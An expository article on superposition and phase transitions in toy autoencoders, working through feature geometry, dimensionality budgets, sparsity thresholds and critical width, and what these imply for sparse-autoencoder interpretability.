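# Phase transitions in how neural networks represent features, and what they imply for interpretability at scale

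## Features, superposition and phase transitions: the basic ideas

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, one per layer. These numbers carry information about properties of the input, called features, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog's ear. Small networks trained on artificial data can change abruptly in how they store features. If the features become slightly rarer, or the layer slightly wider, the network can start to represent a feature it had left out, or features that each had their own dimension can start to share dimensions. Researchers call these changes phase transitions, a term from physics. They matter to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because many of its methods work by extracting individual features from the layer that stores them.

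### Features as directions

Each number in a layer is the activation of one neuron. A layer of m neurons therefore produces a point in an m-dimensional activation space, and m is the layer's width. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in that space. If feature i has value xᵢ and direction wᵢ, and there are n features in all, the activation vector is

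h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

The feature values xᵢ may depend on the input in a complicated way, but the last step, from these values to the activation vector, is a weighted sum. The best-known evidence for this comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

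This picture is a hypothesis with exceptions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), some quantities in language models vary along curved surfaces and some concepts span several dimensions. Nobody yet knows how common these cases are.

A feature is also surprisingly hard to define. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this would include odd mixtures such as cat-plus-car. Another option was to count only properties that people can understand, which would exclude any that people have not understood yet. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

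### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Neural networks would be easier to interpret if each feature had its own neuron. Some vision networks partly work this way, with neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties, and neurons that respond to only one seem to be rare in large language models.

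Superposition is one explanation. An m-dimensional space holds at most m directions at right angles to each other. A network that represents more than m features in that space must therefore let some of their directions overlap, so they cannot all line up with separate neurons.

People often use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably, but they mean different things. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features lie along the axes of a two-neuron layer, so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost, since rotating back restores the original layout. Polysemanticity depends on where the neuron axes lie, whereas the overlap between features, measured by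 the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ, is the same under any rotation. Polysemantic neurons can arise even in a layer with more neurons than features, when random initial weights place several features on one neuron and training leaves them there.

The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt has two conditions. The geometric condition is that the feature directions overlap. The recovery condition is that a single decoder (a function that computes feature values from h) recovers each feature to within a stated error. Overlap alone is not enough, because a plane can contain a thousand directions without making a thousand features available to the rest of the network. Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing these two conditions.

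### The toy autoencoder

No one has a list of the true features of a language model to check a theory against, so Elhage and colleagues built a network for which they had one. An autoencoder is a network that learns to output its own input. Theirs squeezes n synthetic features through a layer of width m, with m smaller than n, and then tries to get them back:

h = Wx  
y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

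The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ. The transpose Wᵀ reads the activation vector along each of those same directions. ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias b has two jobs: for a feature without a direction it supplies a constant guess, the feature's average value, and where it is negative it cuts off small amounts of noise. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the weighted squared error

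L = E[ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

where E is the average over inputs. Each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Three settings do most of the work:

- Sparsity, through the firing probability p, controls how often features collide. The mean number of features active at once is Ē = np, and with independent features a given pair is active together with probability p², which falls much faster than p as features get rarer.
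- Importance, the weight Iᵢ, controls how much the network pays for getting feature i wrong.
- Width m controls how much room there is, and so how far apart n directions can lie.

Sparsity changes how a network represents five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network represents only the two most important ones, in directions at right angles. At p = 0.2 it represents four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it represents all five, arranged in a pentagon.

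Without the ReLU none of this happens. For a simplified linear version of the network, the loss comes down to roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get full-length directions. The right-hand sum is the error from overlap, and in a linear network it always cancels the gain from an extra feature beyond the m-th. The best linear network therefore keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the data. The ReLU changes the balance because it sets negative values for inactive features to zero, so they add no error.

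Later studies change the model's setup. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, give all features equal importance and use n = 10,000. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, study the sparsest case, in which exactly one feature is active at a time. A threshold found in one version may not hold in another. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

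### Interference, worked through

Interference is the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions. Three features in a plane are enough to show what it can and cannot destroy. Place unit directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Every pair has inner product −1/2. Set the bias to zero.

When only feature 1 is active, at strength t, the activation vector is t·w₁, and the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The two negative readings are interference, which the ReLU removes. The output is (t, 0, 0), so the network recovers the input exactly, at any strength, with three features in two dimensions.

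When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength t, the readings are t/2, t/2 and −t, so the output contains the right two features at half their true strength. If one is at most half as strong as the other, its reading falls to zero or below and it disappears from the output. But Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, point out that if at most two of the three features are ever active, and none has a negative value, the position in the plane determines all the values. A better decoder than the ReLU could recover them.

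When all three features are on at equal strength, however, their directions sum to zero, so h = 0, which is also the activation vector when no features are on. No decoder can tell those two inputs apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the same collision with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, then a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point, because the salmon is the dark red plus equal amounts of all three colours.

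So a feature can be missing from a network's output because the decoder is too simple, or because the layer no longer contains the information. The two cases can look identical from the output alone.

More width makes the overlaps smaller. For unit-length directions, the largest overlap between any pair is at least

√( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

a limit that mathematicians know as the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane it equals 1/2, so the 120-degree arrangement is as good as possible. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.03. A single overlap of that size does little harm, but an active feature picks up a contribution from every other active feature, and the contributions accumulate. That is why the number of features active at once matters so much in what follows, often more than the total number n.

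### What a sparse autoencoder does

An experimenter can read the toy autoencoder's feature directions from W, but in a language model they have to be inferred from the activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to estimate them. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a longer list of coefficients, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction and adds the results. Training favours an accurate copy of the activation vector and few nonzero coefficients. Researchers hope that each learned direction then matches one feature of the original network. They have extracted millions of directions from language models with SAEs and related methods.

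Interpretability researchers want to find features because features would let people reason about a network piece by piece instead of all at once. Features also have practical uses. Shi and colleagues review work that monitors a model for a particular concept, steers its output by pushing activations along a direction, or edits knowledge out of it. All of these suffer if the SAE misses a feature or merges two into one. Reconstruction accuracy is a poor warning sign of these errors, since quite different sets of directions can reproduce the same activations well.

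### Phase transitions

In physics, a phase transition is a change from one state of matter to another as some condition, such as temperature, varies. That condition is called the control parameter. The order parameter is a measured quantity whose value differs between the phases. For a magnet, it is the average alignment of the atoms' magnetic moments, or spins.

A transition is discontinuous, or first-order, if the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. It is continuous if the order parameter doesn't jump but the way it varies changes abruptly at one point. The standard example is an iron magnet, whose magnetisation shrinks continuously to zero as it is heated to a critical temperature and stays at zero above it.

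Toy autoencoders show both discontinuous and continuous transitions. A discontinuous transition can occur when two arrangements of feature directions each have a loss that varies smoothly with sparsity, and the two loss curves cross. At the crossing, the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other, and the lowest achievable loss has a kink. Elhage and colleagues confirmed such crossings for two features in one dimension and for five features in two dimensions. In the five-feature case, making one feature rarer changes the arrangement from a pentagon to two opposed pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Guo and colleagues found a continuous transition in experiments where the control parameter is the width and the order parameter is r/n, the effective fraction of features that get a direction of appreciable length. As the width grows, r/n rises and reaches 1, without a jump, at a critical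 width m*.

In physics, phase transitions "cannot occur in any finite system", according to *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009). The order parameter of a finite system is an average over a limited number of states, and each state's share of the average changes smoothly, so the order parameter does too. *Theories of Matter* (2010) works out the smallest case, one spin in a magnetic field of strength B, whose average alignment is tanh B, a smooth S-shaped curve. If a thousand spins are locked together so that they can only flip as a block, the curve becomes tanh(1000B), which is still smooth but so steep that it looks like a step on any ordinary plot. It becomes a true jump only with infinitely many spins.

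How far this applies to networks depends on the kind of transition. The lower of two loss values can switch abruptly from one to the other, even in a network with two features and one dimension, because it is not an average. The crossings in tiny networks are therefore perfectly sharp, and Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "phase change" for discontinuous change in general, without requiring an infinite system. The continuous transition does need the infinite limit, because width comes in whole numbers and so no finite network can have a true corner in r/n as a function of m. Guo and colleagues claim strict sharpness only when Ē and m are both large and n is far larger still. An experiment at finite size shows a bend near m*.

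### Four transitions under one name

Papers on feature representation use "phase transition" for at least four things. Each has its own control parameter.

| Transition | What varies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| In the best representation | Sparsity, importance or width | The arrangement of feature directions with the lowest loss |
| During training | Number of training steps | The arrangement that the current weights are close to |
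| In the Bayesian posterior | Number of training examples | The region of weights that holds most of the probability |
| In recovery | Width or sparsity, with the decoder fixed | Whether the decoder reads features back within a set error |

The crossings and the critical width described above are properties of the best representation, the one with the lowest loss. Experiments only estimate that representation, because training does not always find the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, did not easily move from one geometric arrangement to another. In the five-feature experiment, they fitted each model several times and kept the best result.

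Changes during training happen while the data and the network's width stay fixed. The loss stays on a plateau, then drops suddenly as the feature directions rearrange. Chen and colleagues define such a transition by two critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. The weights are near one critical point and later near the other, and they don't pass near any others in between.

The Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over every possible setting of the weights, given the training examples, and does not depend on a training run. It balances how well a setting fits the data against how complex the solution is. Fit counts for more as the number of examples grows, so most of the probability can move from one arrangement of features to another. For six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that it moved from a pentagon to a hexagon between 600 and 700 examples.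 They never saw this change during training, and they state that transitions in the posterior and transitions in training need not be related. Barriers of high loss may separate two arrangements, leaving gradient descent no easy path between them, whichever one the posterior favours.

Recovery can change while the stored representation stays the same. If the directions are fixed and more features become active at once, a given decoder eventually stops working, and using a better decoder moves the point of failure. In compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, one standard decoder fails sharply once m drops below about k log(n/k), where k is the number of active features. The critical width m* that Guo and colleagues derive grows in the same way, as Ē log(n/Ē), but it is a different kind of threshold. It marks where a trained network begins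 to give every feature a direction, while the compressed-sensing threshold marks where someone who already knows the directions can begin to compute the features' values.

A user of an SAE does not know the true feature directions, so an SAE can fail in ways that none of the four transitions describes. The central question is whether any of these transitions predicts where interpretability methods will fail on a real model. Early results from synthetic data conflict. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a boundary for feature absorption, a failure in which an SAE's direction for a specific feature takes over part of a broader feature that always accompanies it, and the boundary predicts the transitions in a controlled setting. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) looked for the point at which SAEs stop recovering features and start merging them, but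 found neither outcome in 200 training runs. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, using directions that were mostly far from the true ones. In the simplest case, with two features, theory says that the best solution merges them, so the calculated optimum was a poor guide to what the trained SAE learned, even though Plascencia knew the data's true features in advance.

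## When a feature is dropped, shares a dimension or gets its own

The smallest toy autoencoder that cannot give every feature its own dimension has two features and a hidden layer of width 1. This network can drop a feature, store both features along the same line, or give one feature the whole dimension. Its expected loss can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### Two features in one dimension

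With m = 1, each feature direction is a single number, so W = [w₁, w₂]. Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance I, with I at most 1, and let each fire independently with probability p. Elhage and colleagues compare three settings of the weights:

- W = [1, 0] gives feature 1 the dimension and drops feature 2.
- W = [0, 1] does the reverse.
- W = [1, −1] stores both features, in opposite directions.

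We start with zero bias and features that are either 0 or 1. Dropping feature 2 causes an error only when that feature fires, so the expected loss is Ip. Dropping feature 1 instead gives an expected loss of p. This is at least Ip when I is at most 1, so we can ignore W = [0, 1] in that range.

With W = [1, −1] the activation is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only feature 1 fires, h = 1 and the output is (1, 0). If only feature 2 fires, h = −1 and the output is (0, 1). Both are exact. If both fire, they cancel, the output is (0, 0), and the network misses both features at a cost of 1 + I. That happens with probability p², so the expected loss is (1 + I)p². Sharing therefore beats dropping when

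(1 + I)p² < Ip, that is, p < I/(1 + I)

For equally important features the bound is 1/2. For I = 0.1 it is 1/11, or about 0.09:

| p | Loss if the network drops feature 2 | Loss if the features share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.0440 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0110 |
| 1/11 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0028 |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

Both losses vary smoothly with p, but as p falls past 1/11 the better setting changes from [1, 0] to [1, −1], so w₂ jumps from 0 to −1. The lowest loss has a kink at p = 1/11. Its slope is 0.2 just below that point and 0.1 just above it.

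In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, feature strengths vary uniformly between 0 and 1, which lowers the error from sharing a dimension. When both features are active, the weaker one cancels part of the stronger one, and the error in each output equals the strength of the weaker feature. The smaller of two such strengths has a mean square of 1/6, compared with 1/3 for a single strength. Dropping feature 2 therefore gives a loss of Ip/3 and sharing gives (1 + I)p²/6, so sharing is better when p < 2I/(1 + I). For I = 0.1, the bound is 0.18, twice the bound for 0/1 features.

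These bounds give a phase diagram with I on the horizontal axis, from 0.1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, and p on the vertical axis, with dense features at the top. For I above 1 the two features swap roles, and they share the dimension when p < 2/(1 + I). The sharing region is therefore a tent that peaks at I = 1 and p = 1 and falls to p = 0.18 at both edges of the diagram. Above the tent, the network drops feature 2 on the left and gives it the dimension to itself on the right. With 0/1 features the tent is half as high, and a vertical line at I = 1 separates these two regions above its peak.

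### What training finds, and a fourth solution

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point of this diagram, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The trained networks showed the same three regions, with sharp boundaries that blurred only near the point where the regions meet.

The calculation compares only three settings of the weights, and the true optimum may be none of them. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the expected loss exactly for this network, still without a bias, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He found an extra regime, which he called the "confused feature" regime, when features fire often and both are important. The best weights are then close to [1/√2, 1/√2], so both features point the same way. The layer holds only the sum of the two features, and the network outputs half of that sum for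 each. Both features have directions of appreciable length, but no decoder can recover the two features separately from their sum.

At equal importance and with uniform strengths, the confused solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. This is lower than the p/3 loss from dropping a feature, whatever p is, and lower than the p²/3 loss from sharing once p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. But it beats dropping only because the network has no bias. A network with a bias can output the average value of a dropped feature instead of zero, which also reduces its loss to p/3 − p²/4. A bias also moves the boundary of the tent. At I = 0.1, the bound for sharing falls from 0.18 to 0.16 if only the network that drops feature 2 uses a bias.

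In McGrath's solution, the best weights appear to jump at the switch between opposed and confused weights. Elsewhere they vary smoothly with sparsity, which accounts for the blurry patch in the trained diagram.

Whether two crossing losses produce a jump depends on the weights that lie between them. Hold w₁ at 1 and let w₂ = −b take any value from 0 to −1. For 0/1 features the expected loss is

Ip(1 − p)(1 − b²)² + p²(b² + I)

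and the best value is b² = 1 − p/(2I(1 − p)), or zero where that is negative. At I = 0.1 the best b is therefore zero for p above 1/6 and grows steadily as p falls. At p = 1/11, where the two fixed settings tie, b² = 1/2 beats both of them. The weights slide from one arrangement to the other without a jump. With uniform strengths, by contrast, small values of b raise the loss just before larger values start to lower it, so a jump survives. The same calculation at I = 0.1 has w₂ going from about zero to about −0.7 near p = 0.2, then approaching −1 as p falls further. So the sharpness of the boundary depends partly on how strongly features fire, as well as on how often.

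Elhage and colleagues repeated the comparison with three features in two dimensions, two ordinary features of importance 1 and an extra one of importance I. The two ordinary features can now share one dimension and leave the other to the extra feature. With 0/1 features, this gives a loss of 2p², compared with (1 + I)p² if the extra feature shares a dimension with an ordinary one. So when features are sparse, the extra feature goes directly from sharing a dimension to having its own as I passes 1. The trained networks again showed distinct regions.

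Their list of candidates for this case leaves out the triangle, with three directions 120 degrees apart. Whether the triangle is better than a pair plus a dedicated feature again depends on the feature strengths. For three equally important 0/1 features, the triangle's loss is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, which is lower than the alternative's when p is below 1/3. With uniform strengths and very rare features, the triangle's loss is slightly higher, at 3p²/8 compared with p²/3.

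### Fractions of a dimension

With hundreds of features, "dropped", "shared" and "dedicated" are too coarse. Elhage and colleagues therefore measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. The dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds up everything that lies along the same line. A feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1, and a dropped feature has Dᵢ = 0. In an opposed pair, each member has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

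In their main experiment, 400 equally important features pass through a layer of width 30, and sparsity varies. One might expect the share per feature to shrink gradually as features get rarer and the network stores more of them. Instead, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stays at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, because the network arranges its features in opposed pairs. The individual values of Dᵢ cluster at a few fractions, and each fraction corresponds to a shape:

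| Dᵢ | Shape | Features in dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 in 2 |
| 1/2 | Opposed pair | 2 in 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 in 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 in 3 |

The formula gives these values. In a triangle, each direction has inner product −1/2 with the other two, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a tetrahedron, the inner products are −1/3, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4. In each case, the features split the available dimensions evenly.

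A layer of width 30 contains many such shapes, in subspaces at right angles to one another. For example, five points spread out on a sphere form two triangular pyramids joined at the base. This figure consists of a triangle in one plane and a pair of opposite points on a line at right angles to it. The three features in the triangle therefore have Dᵢ = 2/3 and the two in the pair have Dᵢ = 1/2, whereas each would have 3/5 if all five shared the three dimensions equally. Features in different subspaces do not interfere, so only a few features can disturb a given one.

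The shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other. When a single feature is active, the loss from interference behaves somewhat like that repulsion. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model, and they were less confident in it than in the existence of superposition.

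Most of these shapes need equally important features. When importance varies, a network can drop some features, make others share dimensions and give others their own. In a run with 5 dimensions and 20 features, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before, the network kept only the five most important while features were dense. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, and the most important did so only later. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes a network trained with 32 features, 8 dimensions and p = 0.05, where each feature was 10% less important than the one before. The network dropped the ten least important features entirely and represented the other 22.

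As features come to differ more in sparsity, their geometric arrangement distorts gradually before it switches to a different one. In the pentagon experiment of Elhage and colleagues, four features kept p = 0.05 while p varied for the fifth. When the fifth fired more often, the other four moved away from it. When it fired less often, they moved toward it, and they switched to two opposed pairs once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. A network close to such a switch looks little different from one that is far from it.

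Features that always fire together can merge into a single direction. With six features in two dimensions, grouped into three such pairs, the trained networks arranged all six in a hexagon when p was below about 0.05, with the members of each pair side by side. As p rose, one pair merged, then a second, and by p = 0.25 all three had merged. A merged direction represents the sum of its two features but not their difference. If features in real networks are often correlated, as seems likely, merging should be counted as a fourth outcome, alongside being dropped, sharing a dimension and getting a dedicated one.

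### A limit on the total, and when sharing pays

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study the same quantity under the name of capacity. They define it as ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², and Shi and colleagues point out that multiplying the top and bottom of the earlier formula by ‖wᵢ‖² gives exactly this. The main fact about it is a budget:

D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ ≤ rank(W) ≤ m

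To prove this, let G = WᵀW, the matrix of all inner products wᵢ·wⱼ. Then Dᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between the i-th coordinate axis and the i-th column of G. That column lies in the column space of G, whose dimension is the rank of W, so Dᵢ is at most the squared length of the axis's projection onto that space. These squared lengths add up to the rank over all n axes, so the sum of the Dᵢ is at most the rank.

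Training then has to divide up to m dimensions among n features. Scherlis and colleagues treat this like dividing a fixed budget in economics. At the optimum, a little more capacity must lower the loss equally for every feature with a fractional share of a dimension, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if, when its share reaches 1, more capacity for it would still lower the loss more than the same amount for the others. It gets nothing if even its first bit of capacity would lower the loss less. Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns. If each addition of capacity lowers the loss more than the last, the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

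To find out which case applies, they use a network simple enough to solve. The target is a single number, v₁x₁² + … + vₙxₙ², where vᵢ says how much feature i matters. The network has m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up their outputs. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best choice of bias, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

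Here κ is the kurtosis, the mean of xᵢ⁴ when the variance is 1. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is large when most of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. The left-hand sum is the error from giving features the wrong weight, and the right-hand sum is interference. As kurtosis grows, interference matters less relative to the weighting error.

Minimising this loss gives each feature a fractional share exactly when

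2λ/(κ − 1) < vᵢ < λ

where λ is a threshold fixed by the requirement that the shares add up to m. The network drops features below this range and gives a dimension each to features above it. If κ is 3 or less, the range is empty. The m features with the largest vᵢ then get a dimension each and the rest get nothing.

If a feature x is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and zero otherwise, the means of x² and x⁴ are both p. Its kurtosis is therefore p/p² = 1/p. Sharing a dimension helps only when the kurtosis is above 3, which here requires p below 1/3. If the feature is instead uniform between −a and a when it fires, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), and the upper limit on p rises to 0.6.

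The formulas that Scherlis and colleagues derive also give the width of the sharing region. Take six ±1 features and three neurons, with vᵢ = 1 for five of the features and vᵢ = V for the sixth:

| p | Kurtosis | Network drops the sixth feature if V is below | Sixth feature has its own dimension if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.88 |
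| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 2.43 |

At p = 1/3, the sixth feature jumps from having no dimension to having a full one as V passes 1. When features are rarer, its share of a dimension rises continuously from 0 to 1 between the two bounds, with an abrupt change in slope at each bound. Sparsity therefore smooths out the sharp switch seen with dense features in this network.

Scherlis and colleagues trained both their own network and the toy autoencoder with three different activation functions. Their network gave much the same phase diagram each time, with a sharp switch at mild sparsity and a smoother one at higher sparsity. In the autoencoder, by contrast, even sparse features occupied fixed fractions of a dimension, and there was a large region in which a feature's share stayed near 1/2. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder kept a feature in superposition even when that feature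 was orders of magnitude more important than any other, but it did not do this with six features in five dimensions.

The two networks also arrange their features differently. The autoencoder forms many small groups of features, so a suitable rotation of the layer would leave each neuron responding to only a few features. The squaring network puts all the features that share dimensions into one large group, so every neuron responds to many of them. Someone studying individual neurons would find the squaring network much harder to interpret, although the same budget applies to both networks.

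Shi and colleagues warn against applying the kurtosis threshold to other models, and the two-feature case shows why. A 0/1 feature shifted to have mean zero has kurtosis above 3 only when p, the probability that it equals 1, is below 0.21 or above 0.79. In the ReLU network, having two equally important 0/1 features share a dimension is already better than dropping one when p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the network that drops a feature can use a bias.

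### How well the sharp boundaries hold up

All the networks so far are dense, meaning every input passes through all the weights. Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each input to a few of several sub-networks, called experts. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built toy autoencoders of this kind, where each expert has its own W and bias and the router picks one expert per input. They drew a phase diagram for each expert with two features in one dimension, three features in one dimension, and three features in two dimensions.

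With a single expert, Chaudhari and colleagues saw the same clear boundaries as Elhage and colleagues. With more experts, the discrete changes disappeared. Some experts in the two-expert networks still resembled the dense case, but their transitions were more gradual, and in each network one expert tended to specialise in the most important feature. For p between about 0.3 and 0.5, several diagrams were a patchwork of dropped, shared and dedicated features. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that different arrangements have similar losses in this range, so training does not settle consistently on one of them.

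Routing may not be the whole explanation. Each added expert also increases the network's total width. In the smallest case, two experts of width 1 have room for both features, and a network with spare room is less likely to drop one. Training was also less stable with more experts, and scatter between neighbouring points can hide a boundary. Chaudhari and colleagues compared networks of equal total size, with 100 features and 20 dimensions divided among up to 20 experts. Networks with more experts had fewer features per dimension but a higher loss than the dense network. They measured how much features share dimensions, but not how abruptly the sharing begins. Even so, a boundary measured in a dense toy model is a poor guide to a mixture-of-experts model until someone checks it there.

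Too little training can also create a false transition. Bal trained networks of width 20 with 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, at seven levels of sparsity and with three random seeds for each combination. The networks with 20 features served as a check, since every feature can have its own dimension and sharing has no benefit. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features in these networks appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and about 82% at p = 0.01. A researcher without that check could easily have reported a transition driven by sparsity. The effect disappeared after 8,000 steps. Rare features appear in few training examples, so the network needs longer to learn them.

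For the crowded networks, Bal reports the fraction of features that count as dedicated:

| p | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 or less | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Twenty dimensions cannot hold 160 dedicated features, so the entries of 1.00 cannot mean that every feature has its own dimension. They probably result from Bal's formula for Dᵢ, which uses wᵢ in the denominator where Elhage and colleagues use the unit vector ŵᵢ. When features are dense and equally important, a network does best by keeping some 20-dimensional subspace and discarding the rest, which makes WᵀW a projection matrix. For any projection matrix, Bal's formula gives exactly 1 for every feature, however small its real share of a dimension. The 1.00 entries most likely come from networks that still use this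 linear solution.

Read that way, the table shows when networks stop using the linear solution. With 40 features, most have stopped by the time p falls to 0.7. With 80 or 160 features, the change doesn't come until p is around 0.4. Features must therefore be rarer for superposition to take over when there are more of them per dimension, although a caption in the paper describes the opposite trend. One likely reason is that more features are active at once. At p = 0.7, about 28 are active in a network with 40 features and 112 in one with 160, so the ReLU has far more interference to remove.

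In the most crowded setting, with 160 features and p = 0.01, every feature scored about 0.08, which would count as dropped under Bal's cut-off of 0.1. But the network had clearly stored the features, because the squared length of their directions averaged about 1.40 and it reconstructed its inputs with low loss. Bal calls this "diffuse sharing" and leaves open whether it is a separate phase. Multiplying the score by the squared length gives the dimensionality used by Elhage and colleagues. The result is about 0.11, close to the 0.125 each feature would get if 160 features split 20 dimensions evenly. The features therefore appear to share the whole layer almost equally, each overlapping slightly with many others, and small shapes aren't needed to explain the numbers.

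## How width decides how many features are represented

In the smallest networks, the best solution is a definite shape, such as an opposed pair or a pentagon. With thousands of features, individual overlaps matter less than their average size, as the diffuse sharing in Bal's most crowded networks suggests. Guo and colleagues study this larger scale, asking how many features a toy autoencoder represents at a given width and how wide it must be to represent them all.

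### From two groups of features to one

Their main experiment has n = 10,000 features of equal importance. Each fires independently with probability 0.005, so an average input has Ē = 50 active features. An active feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The data stay the same while the width m varies across networks.

After training, the length ‖wᵢ‖ of a feature's direction shows whether the network represents that feature. In narrow networks the lengths form two tight groups, one near zero and the other of order 1, and the biases split in the same way. In wider networks more features belong to the second group, and beyond a certain width all 10,000 lengths lie close to a single value. Representation is partial when there are two groups and full when only the second remains. Guo and colleagues define the critical width m* as the smallest width at which representation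 is full.

Every feature in this experiment has the same importance and statistics, so these can't determine which features a narrow network drops. That presumably depends on the random initial weights and training inputs.

To count the stored features without choosing a cut-off for length, Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio

r = (Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖⁴

If k directions have equal length and the rest are zero, r equals k. Directions of nearly zero length add almost nothing to r. For example, three directions of length 1 and one of length 0.1 give r ≈ 3.02. The order parameter is r/n, the fraction of features represented.

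Each feature is close to all-or-nothing, but r/n changes continuously with width. A slightly wider network stores a few more features, which barely change the fraction when n is large. If n = 10,000 and r/n = 0.4, about 4,000 features have directions of full length and the other 6,000 have directions of almost zero length, rather than all 10,000 having directions at 40% of full length.

A represented feature also has only a small fraction of a dimension to itself. If r feature directions of equal length are spread evenly over m dimensions, each has a dimensionality of about m/r, or about 0.035 for 10,000 features in a layer of width 350.

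Bal's experiments showed that when features are rare, too little training can produce what looks like a transition. This is less of a risk in Guo and colleagues' experiments, which use 10,000 fresh inputs at every training step, so each feature fires about 50 times per step. Extending training from 30,000 to 50,000 steps changed nothing, and ten random seeds gave nearly identical values of r/n in the settings they repeated. However, they did not try to locate m* precisely. By analogy with physics, random variation should also grow near a continuous transition, but they saw only a mild increase in the variation of r/n below the transition and no peak in the variation of the loss. Their case for a transition therefore rests on the merging of the two groups and on r/n leveling off at 1.

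### Superposition on both sides

A network that represents only some of the features (r < n) can still be in superposition, because superposition occurs whenever r exceeds m. r was larger than m at every width that Guo and colleagues tested, so directions overlapped on both sides of m*.

A network with sparse features should always use superposition, for the same reason that two sparse features are best represented in one shared dimension. At p = 0.005, giving a dropped feature the direction opposite to a stored one removes about 200 times as much loss as it adds.

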